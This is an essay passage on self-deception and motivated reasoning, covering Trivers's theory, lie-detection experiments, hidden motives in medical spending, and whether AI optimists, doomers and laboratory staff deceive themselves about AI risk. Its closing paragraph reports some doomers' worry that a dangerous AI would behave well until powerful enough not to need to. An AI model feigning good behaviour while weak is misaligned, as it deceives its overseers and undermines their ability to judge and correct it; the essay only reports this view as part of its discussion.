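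It is less clear that the debaters came to believe in their side in order to persuade. Schwardmann and colleagues found that self-persuasion came partly from thinking up more arguments for one's own side. Anyone who does that for fifteen minutes and then forgets how one-sided the exercise was will end up leaning the same way, whether or not it helps them win. In Trivers's favour, judges did give higher scores to debaters whose beliefs happened to match their side. But those debaters may have scored higher because they found it easier to think of good arguments for something they already believed.

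### Do liars give themselves away?

Trivers's argument also depends on how often people catch deliberate liars. *Good Liars Are Neither ‘Dark’ Nor Self-Deceptive* (Wright, Berry and colleagues, 2015) reports an experiment in which 75 people, in groups of five, took turns stating real or invented opinions on subjects such as nuclear power. The rest of the group judged whether each speaker was lying, and the best liars and judges could win £50. The judges were right 51.5 per cent of the time, no better than guessing.

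Lying was still harder than telling the truth. Liars took 5.5 seconds to start speaking, while truth-tellers took 4.1 seconds. Liars also spoke for less time and reported more guilt, anxiety and mental effort. This supports the claim that lying is mentally demanding, and it shows that liars leave clues, which the listeners failed to use.

Wright and colleagues found that participants who scored high on a self-deception questionnaire were less believable in general, even when telling the truth, and felt less confident when lying. This is weak evidence against Trivers, partly because the study compared five personality measures with four measures of performance, and one of those 20 comparisons could easily look significant by chance. More importantly, the experimenters told participants when to lie, so participants knew they were lying and self-deception could not help them.

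Von Hippel and Trivers reply that laboratory experiments underestimate how well people detect lies, because the liars are usually strangers, little is at stake and the listeners cannot ask questions. Sam, by contrast, has known Sally for years and can ask her where she was last night. This reply is reasonable, but it helps Trivers less than it seems to, because self-deception is useful only to the extent that people catch liars by their manner rather than by checking the facts. Believing her own story would keep Sally from looking nervous, but it would not make the story any more plausible to Sam if a friend had told him she was at the theatre with Jones.

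### Adaptation or by-product

Van Leeuwen's *Spandrels of Self-Deception* starts from the same puzzle as Trivers. Pain exists for biological reasons, so an animal that relieves its distress by ignoring the cause ought to do worse in the long run. But Van Leeuwen thinks self-deception exists only as a by-product of other traits, and did not evolve because it was useful. He calls it a spandrel, the biologists Stephen Jay Gould and Richard Lewontin's term for such by-products. They borrowed the word from architecture, where it refers to the roughly triangular spaces that builders create unintentionally when they put a dome on arches.

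Mele's account suggests how self-deception could be such a by-product. The habits of thought he blames are usually sensible, but they sometimes lead people to deceive themselves, and this would be so even if self-deception had never helped anybody.

This view also covers cases that Trivers's theory does not easily explain. The jealous husband who wrongly believes that his wife is unfaithful has nobody to persuade. The students who convinced themselves that they could predict the sex of Korean characters had nobody to persuade either, although wanting to impress the experimenters might have played a part.

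Both theories, that self-deception is a strategy for persuading others and that it is a by-product, predict the Munich result. People there became more confident when they could make money by convincing someone, which looks more like a strategy, but a by-product could respond to money too. In Mele's terms, the €15 prize changed the error cost, because a contestant who underrated himself now stood to lose by it. A better test would compare people who have to persuade an audience with people who would gain just as much from being confident for some other reason. If those with an audience deceived themselves more, that would favour Trivers.

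### The mind as press secretary

Trivers wrote about hiding motives as well as facts, and the writer Kevin Simler and the economist Robin Hanson developed the part about motives in *The Elephant in the Brain* (2018). They argue that people often act to gain status, allies or mates while sincerely giving nobler reasons. The title refers to this selfishness, which everyone has a reason not to notice.

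Their argument starts from the fact that human groups enforce rules and care about intentions. People more readily forgive someone who breaks a rule by accident than someone who breaks it on purpose. They also think less of a donor who gives to charity to be admired. People therefore benefit from having a respectable motive to show others. Someone fully aware of a less respectable motive might reveal it unintentionally.

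Simler and Hanson compare the conscious mind to a president's press secretary, who has to explain decisions other people made. When a decision had an embarrassing reason, the press secretary does his job better if he doesn't know that reason, because he can then deny it honestly. His explanations are meant for other people, unlike self-signalling, which is aimed at oneself.

Some of their evidence comes from patients whose surgeons had cut the connection between the two halves of the brain to treat epilepsy. The neuroscientist Michael Gazzaniga showed a chicken's claw to the half of one patient's brain that controlled speech, and a snowy scene to the other half. With the hand controlled by the half that had seen the snow, the patient pointed to a picture of a shovel. When Gazzaniga asked him why, he said that you need a shovel to clean out a chicken shed. People can evidently make up reasons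 for what they do without realising it. But this patient had nothing embarrassing to hide. He invented a reason because he didn't know the real one, so his case does not show that people invent reasons to look good.

### Medicine as a way of showing care

In the second half of the book, Simler and Hanson look for hidden motives in ten areas of life, including charity, education, religion and medicine. People say they go to the doctor to get well, but Simler and Hanson argue that people also use medicine to show that they care about each other, much as a mother kisses a child's bruised knee, and to find out who cares about them. If so, people will use more medicine than their health requires.

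Their main evidence is an experiment that the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, ran between 1974 and 1982. RAND randomly assigned about 5,800 people to insurance plans. Some plans made care free, and others made patients pay most of their bills up to a limit. People with free care used roughly 45 per cent more of it than those on the least generous plan. On average they ended up no healthier, with a few exceptions, such as lower blood pressure among poorer patients who had started with high readings.

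Oregon's 2008 lottery for places in Medicaid, the public insurance programme for people on low incomes, had similar results. After about two years, people who had gained insurance used more care, were less likely to be depressed and worried less about money. Their blood pressure, cholesterol and blood sugar had not clearly improved.

Simler and Hanson's claim is about the extra care that people use when it becomes cheaper, not about vaccines or emergency surgery, and they do not conclude that medicine is useless. The strongest objection is that people might use too much medicine even if they cared only about health. An insured patient has little to lose by accepting a treatment that probably won't help. Most patients cannot tell which treatments work, and a doctor who earns a fee for each one has a reason to recommend more.

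Simler and Hanson accept that people have several motives at once, including health, but argue that a wish to show care explains many oddities that would otherwise each need their own explanation. For example, they cite a survey in which only 8 per cent of patients about to have dangerous heart surgery would pay $50 to find out the death rates at nearby hospitals. This is strange if patients mainly want to survive, and less strange if they go to hospital partly so that others can see it. But a frightened patient with no hidden wish to show or receive care might also refuse, simply to avoid bad news.

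Some also dispute that the extra care does so little. The blogger Scott Alexander argued in 2024 that the insurance experiments were too small to detect benefits that trials of individual treatments had already established. Hanson replied that he meant extra care, not medicine as a whole. But a much larger experiment, reported by Jacob Goldin, Ithai Lurie and Janet McCubbin in 2021, does bear on extra care. The US tax authority sent letters about health insurance to 3.9 million households, chosen at random from those that had paid a penalty for not having any. More people took out insurance as a result, and fewer middle-aged people died over the next two years.

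Patients and their families may not be deceiving themselves about their motives, even if Simler and Hanson are right about why people use so much medicine. A daughter who flies home to sit by her father's hospital bed may know that she is doing so to show that she cares.

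## Are optimists, doomers and laboratory staff deceiving themselves about AI?

People who disagree about artificial intelligence often accuse each other of self-deception. AI optimists expect advanced AI to go well. Doomers, a term used mostly by their critics, think it will probably lead to human extinction or to people losing control of it. Both sides also accuse the staff of AI laboratories, the companies that build the most advanced systems, of deceiving themselves.

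### Status, pay and fear among doomers

Marc Andreessen (2023), a venture capitalist who invests in AI, attacked the doomers' motives in his essay *Why AI Will Save the World*. He compares campaigners for AI regulation to two groups of Americans who supported Prohibition, Baptists who thought alcohol was wicked and bootleggers who made money selling it illegally. According to SiliconANGLE (2023), he considers the AI Baptists "naive ideologues" and the AI bootleggers "cynical operators" who hope that regulation will protect them from competition. The bootleggers know what they are doing, so only the Baptists could be deceiving themselves.

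Andreessen finds the Baptists' position so extreme that he questions their motives, which he says he would not normally do. He suggests that some scientists play up the danger of their work because it makes them seem important, that people with jobs in AI safety earn their living by raising alarm, and that the movement has turned into a cult. His firm evidently still stands by the essay, since it reissued an interview about it, *AI Will Save The World with Marc Andreessen and Martin Casado* (2023), in January 2026.

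Presumably no doomer wants humanity to die out, so if Andreessen is right, doomers are "twisted" self-deceivers, who believe what they want to be false. A doomer might want to hold the belief for the sake of his salary or friends while hoping it is wrong. Fear could also cause twisted self-deception. Someone who most dreads being complacent will need far more evidence to believe that AI is safe than that it is dangerous, like the husband who most dreads wrongly trusting his wife.

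People can fear a catastrophe without exaggerating how likely it is. Someone who puts the chance at one in ten can reasonably call for drastic precautions, and an opponent may wrongly conclude that this person thinks disaster is certain.

Status is also a doubtful motive for believing in AI doom. The journalist Jasmine Sun, who interviews AI researchers off the record, told Zershaaneh Qureshi in June 2026 that people who want to build AI quickly have made "doomer" almost a slur. She thinks this puts young people off safety work, although warnings from pioneers such as Geoffrey Hinton have partly protected the technical side of the field. In Silicon Valley, a wish for status should therefore push people away from believing in doom, though it might do the opposite among people whose friends are all worried about AI.

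Andreessen also asks what testable hypothesis the Baptists have and what would falsify it. This is a better objection than the one about their motives because it concerns their evidence. But it also applies to optimists who are confident that AI will never become dangerous.

### Hope and money among optimists

Critics soon turned Andreessen's charge against him. Disconnect, a technology newsletter, pointed out that his firm had been one of the biggest promoters of cryptocurrency and had begun promoting AI after the crypto boom collapsed. An investor in AI gains if governments and the public think well of the technology. If Trivers was right, an investor who believes his own claims will also be better at persuading them.

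An investor can reply that he invested because he already believed AI would succeed, and that he has a strong reason to judge accurately how well it will work because he loses money if he overrates it. He has less reason to be accurate about how dangerous it is. He would share the harm from wrongly thinking AI safe with everyone else, but he would lose profits to his competitors if he wrongly thought it dangerous. Financial interest is therefore a more plausible source of false beliefs about AI's danger than about its progress.

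Hope alone is a weaker explanation. In *Good News Is Not a Sufficient Condition for Motivated Reasoning* (2020), the economist Michael Thaler found that people did not trust good news more than bad on subjects that do not reflect on them personally, such as cancer survival and infant mortality. An optimist who simply likes the idea of a world without disease may be no more biased than Thaler's participants, but one who has built a career on AI also has a personal stake.

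### Laboratory staff who expect harm and build anyway

Critics say laboratory staff fail to see the danger in what they build because of high pay, a sense of mission and the need to defend their employer. Staff who work on safety can also be accused of the opposite, because Andreessen thinks their pay makes them exaggerate the danger.

Sun's interviews suggest that many researchers at the leading AI laboratories are aware of the harm their work could do. When she asked what advice they would give an ordinary 17-year-old, almost all of them had no idea and said they did not expect many jobs to be left. Some think there is a chance that AI will kill everyone. They keep building it anyway, some because they are optimistic about what it will do for humanity, some because they think it is coming whatever they do, and some because they want to secure their own future before AI creates a "permanent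 underclass".

These researchers may be wrong to act as they do, but they are not deceiving themselves about the danger, because they hold the unwelcome belief and act in spite of it. A few people in the field do not find the belief unwelcome. One told Sun he was more worried that "the monkeys", meaning humans, would still be in charge. Sun doesn't think this view is common. The man's values are unusual, but that does not mean he has misread any evidence.

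Self-deception is more likely in the reasons people give for continuing to work on AI. A well-paid researcher with doubts has an obvious motive to believe that somebody else would build the same system anyway, since this relieves him of responsibility, though the belief may also be true.

People with a sense of mission may be biased and know it. In *People recognize and condone their own morally motivated reasoning*, the psychologists Cusimano and Lombrozo found that people are mostly aware of their own bias when they think it is morally right. A researcher who believes that AI will cure diseases might know that he judges its risks leniently and think that he should. He would not meet Mele's sixth condition for self-deception, and neither would Holton's cheerful woman, who admits that she ignores certain facts.

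Laboratory staff could also be less worried than outsiders without anyone having changed their mind. Suppose that 500 of 1,000 qualified researchers think AI very dangerous and the rest do not. If 100 of the worried and 400 of the unworried take laboratory jobs, 80 per cent of the staff will be unworried, compared with half of all the researchers. If some worried staff later resign, the figure will rise further. Telling selection from self-deception would require asking the same people before and after they joined. Even then, those who became less worried might have learned something reassuring.

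### Why the charge is hard to prove

Mele's conditions for self-deception require the person's belief to be false. Nobody can yet show that it is false that AI will go well, or that it will end in disaster, so anyone who calls the other side self-deceived is assuming that the other side is wrong, which is the point in dispute.

An accuser can also identify a real motive for a belief but be wrong to think the belief is false. In her 2019 essay "The AI Timelines Scam", the AI researcher Jessica Taylor argued that incentives to predict that human-level AI would arrive soon distorted people's views, whether or not they noticed. One reader replied that somebody could write an equally convincing essay about bias in the other direction. Another pointed out that many prominent researchers said such AI was far off and had a motive to say so, because they feared that hype would make the field lose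 its funding.

Six years later, one commenter on the essay admitted having been far too sceptical about AI's practical impact. The commenter wrote that the people promoting AI in 2019 had been right that it was underrated, whatever their incentives. But someone who correctly predicts how much AI will improve can still be wrong about how dangerous it is.

Even showing that a motive has affected someone's reasoning is hard. Suppose Olga starts out thinking AI is equally likely to go well or badly, so her odds are 1 to 1. She then reads a reassuring safety report, of a kind that is twice as likely to appear if AI will go well than if it will go badly. The report should move her odds to 2 to 1, or a 67 per cent chance that AI goes well. But she wants to be reassured, and in Thaler's model a wish acts like an extra piece of evidence. If her wish triples the odds, she ends up at 6 to 1, or 86 per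 cent.

Boris has no such wish, but he had read other reports and started at 3 to 1. The same report doubles his odds, so he also ends up at 6 to 1. Someone who knows only that both read the report and came away 86 per cent confident cannot tell which of them is biased. In 2025 the political scientist Andrew Little proved a general version of this result. If researchers do not know people's starting beliefs and have only a rough indicator of their motives, such as their political party, they can always explain a motivated reasoner's conclusions as those of an unbiased person who started with different beliefs.

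Asking Olga for her starting belief would rule out Boris's explanation, but not every innocent one. She might have had good reason to think the report was much stronger evidence than it looked, six times as likely to appear if AI is going to go well as if it isn't. *Reasoning about climate change* makes a similar point about bad news. When a report contradicts much of what a person knows, they can rationally conclude that its source is unreliable. A doomer who distrusts a company's safety report and an optimist who distrusts a campaign group's warning may therefore both be reasoning well.

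### Experiments that can detect a motive

Celniker and Ditto dealt with part of this problem in 2024 by measuring people's prior beliefs as well as their political preferences. People rated a scientific study's methods lower when its results went against their politics and beliefs than when they did not know the results. Political preferences affected the ratings independently of prior beliefs.

Thaler's design in *The Fake News Effect* (2020) also controls how informative the evidence is. People first answer a factual question with a number that they think the truth is equally likely to be above or below. They then receive a message that the truth is above or below that number, from a source that is either always right or always wrong, and have to judge which kind of source it is. Since they thought both directions equally likely, the direction gives no clue to the source, and an unbiased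 person will trust both messages equally. Participants put more trust in messages that favoured the answer they wanted. Researchers could use this design to test optimists and doomers on settled facts about AI, but not on whether AI will cause a catastrophe, because nobody knows the right answer.

Another solution is to assign motives at random, so that the groups start with the same beliefs on average. In 2026, Hubeny, Nahon and Gawronski did this by giving people a sham personality test, telling them they matched a certain national character and putting them on a team such as "team France". Even this slight loyalty had a small but clear effect on how people judged misinformation.

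Little and Nunnari (2025), in *Does Partisanship or Arguing Activate Political Motivated Reasoning?*, varied the order in which people received information. An unbiased person should reach the same conclusion whatever the order. But people who first learn which side they are on may interpret everything after that in that side's favor.

In Little and Nunnari's first study, Americans learned which party's politicians supported a ballot proposal either before or after reading reasons for or against it. The order made no difference. In the second study, the researchers randomly assigned participants to argue for or against a proposal. Among people who learned their side only after reading the information, those who had to defend the proposal were about 7 per cent more likely than those who had to oppose it to say that they would vote in favour. Among people who knew their side before reading,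 the difference was nearly 12 per cent.

If the same holds for AI, belonging to a camp matters less than having to argue for it. That would weaken Andreessen's suggestion that doomers believe what their group believes. It would strengthen the charge of self-deception against people who regularly argue a case in public, including investors, campaigners and company spokespeople. It would also fit the finding that debaters came to believe the side the organisers had given them. New employees who have to defend a laboratory before they have studied the risks are in much the same position as the participants who knew their side from the start.

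### What Germans made of a simple table

The most direct experimental evidence about AI comes from *Motivated reasoning about artificial intelligence in public policy* (Hemesath and Tepe, 2025), which reports two preregistered studies of German adults, with 1,692 people in the first and 2,464 in the second. In the first study, people saw a table of satisfied and dissatisfied applicants for parking permits at two offices. One office had 348 satisfied applicants and 98 dissatisfied, and the other had 202 and 41. The second office did better, with 83 per cent satisfied against 78, but anyone who compares only the numbers of satisfied applicants will pick the first.

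Some people saw the offices labelled as two municipalities. Others saw the same numbers labelled as human clerks and an AI system, with the AI ahead in some tables and the clerks ahead in others. In the municipality group, people's attitudes to AI made no difference to their answers. With the AI labels, people were about 20 percentage points more likely to answer correctly than the municipality group when the right answer strongly suited their attitude to AI, and more than 20 points less likely when it strongly went against it.

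The second study found a similar pattern for the safety of self-driving cars. For predictions of whether prisoners would reoffend, attitudes made people worse at accepting unwelcome answers but no better at finding welcome ones. Whether people wanted stricter regulation of AI mattered much less than how they felt about AI, except for the predictions about prisoners.

Unlike beliefs about the future of AI, these answers were definitely right or wrong. But Hemesath and Tepe measured attitudes rather than assigning them, so Little's problem remains. Only 52 per cent of answers about parking permits were correct, which is close to guessing. People who could not understand the table and relied on their existing views of AI would produce the same results without wanting a particular answer to be true. Most people who answer a survey about parking permits also have much less invested in AI than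 laboratory staff or campaigners do.

### How far bias could move a careful thinker

An AI safety researcher who used to study the neuroscience of bias has roughly estimated how much small biases could compound when people think about AI risk. The researcher assumes that bias enters at four stages: how a person frames the question, which evidence they look at, how they judge it and what they remember. At each stage, bias multiplies the odds in favour of the view the person already leans towards. For a thinker who is careful about which evidence to look at, the factors are 1.25 for framing, 1.1 for selection, 1.12 for judgement and 1.1 for memory. The researcher then applies the same four factors again, because the people this thinker trusts are biased too.

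Together the eight factors multiply the odds by about 2.86. Since the biases will not all push the same way, the estimate includes only 70 per cent of the excess over 1, which gives 1 + 0.7 × 1.86 = 2.30. If the evidence is evenly balanced, the thinker's odds become 2.30 to 1 instead of 1 to 1, which raises confidence from 50 per cent to just under 70. The same method gives 58 per cent for someone who is very careful at every stage and 97 per cent for someone in an echo chamber.

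Most of the inputs are guesses. The factor for judging evidence comes from studies in which people rated evidence that suited them roughly 8 to 16 per cent higher, but treating a 12 per cent better rating as multiplying the odds by 1.12 is a further assumption. The researcher found no usable evidence on framing and little on memory, largely assumed that other people's biases match one's own, and guessed the 70 per cent. Framing matters most, since the result falls to about 61 per cent without its two factors. With only the factor for judging evidence, the result is 53 per cent.

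The way a question is framed may well have a large effect on estimates of AI risk, even when people have no motive to reach a particular answer. In 2022 Joe Carlsmith listed six things that would all have to happen for AI to cause a disaster, and multiplied their probabilities to get about 5 per cent. The same year, Nate Soares listed things that would all have to go right to avoid one, and put the chance of disaster above 90 per cent. A long list of conditions tends to make an outcome that requires all of them look unlikely.

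The estimate also cannot show which side is wrong, because the same biases would make an optimist 70 per cent confident that AI will go well and a doomer 70 per cent confident that it will not.

### Remedies

Telling people to be objective does not seem to be enough to make them so. In a 2006 study, Taber and Lodge told participants to set their feelings aside, but those with the strongest views and most knowledge still spent longer on arguments they disagreed with, and used most of the extra time to find fault with them.

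Giving people more information often has only a limited effect too, according to a review by Hutmacher, Reichardt and Altenmüller (2025), *Known Unknowns in Motivated Reasoning*. The review suggests that information leaves people's underlying identity and worldview unchanged. Some studies have found that information works better when scientists clearly agree, but they do not clearly agree about the dangers of AI.

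Analytic thinking may reduce self-deception. *Bayesian or biased?* compared people's political beliefs after they had seen new evidence with what an unbiased reasoner would have concluded, and found that more analytic people came closer to the unbiased answer. Some psychologists have suspected instead that clever people are better at defending what they want to believe, which would be worrying for AI because many clever people work in the field.

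Lilley and Wheaton (2024), in *Are Preconceptions Postconceptions?*, tested a more specific remedy. They told one group a fact relevant to a political question and asked what they now believed. They asked another group what they would believe if the same fact were true. People changed their views less in response to the real fact than to the hypothetical one, particularly when the fact was unwelcome. But according to UCLA Anderson Review, people who first answered the hypothetical question and then learned that the fact was true were the most likely to change their views. Wheaton suggests that the earlier answer "ties their hands". The method worked only when the second question was exactly the same as the first.

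People who argue about AI could do the same. A laboratory could announce which test results would make it stop training a model, and doomers could say which results would make them less worried. The doomers' statement would also answer Andreessen's question about falsification. Both statements would have to be precise, since the people who tracked dots on a screen could flatter themselves only when their feedback was vague. Little and Nunnari's second study suggests that it would be best to make them before anyone has to defend a side in public.

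This remedy works only if both sides can agree on a test. Some doomers expect a dangerous AI to behave well until it is powerful enough not to need to, so good behaviour today would not reassure them. Their opponents could easily mistake that for self-deception.
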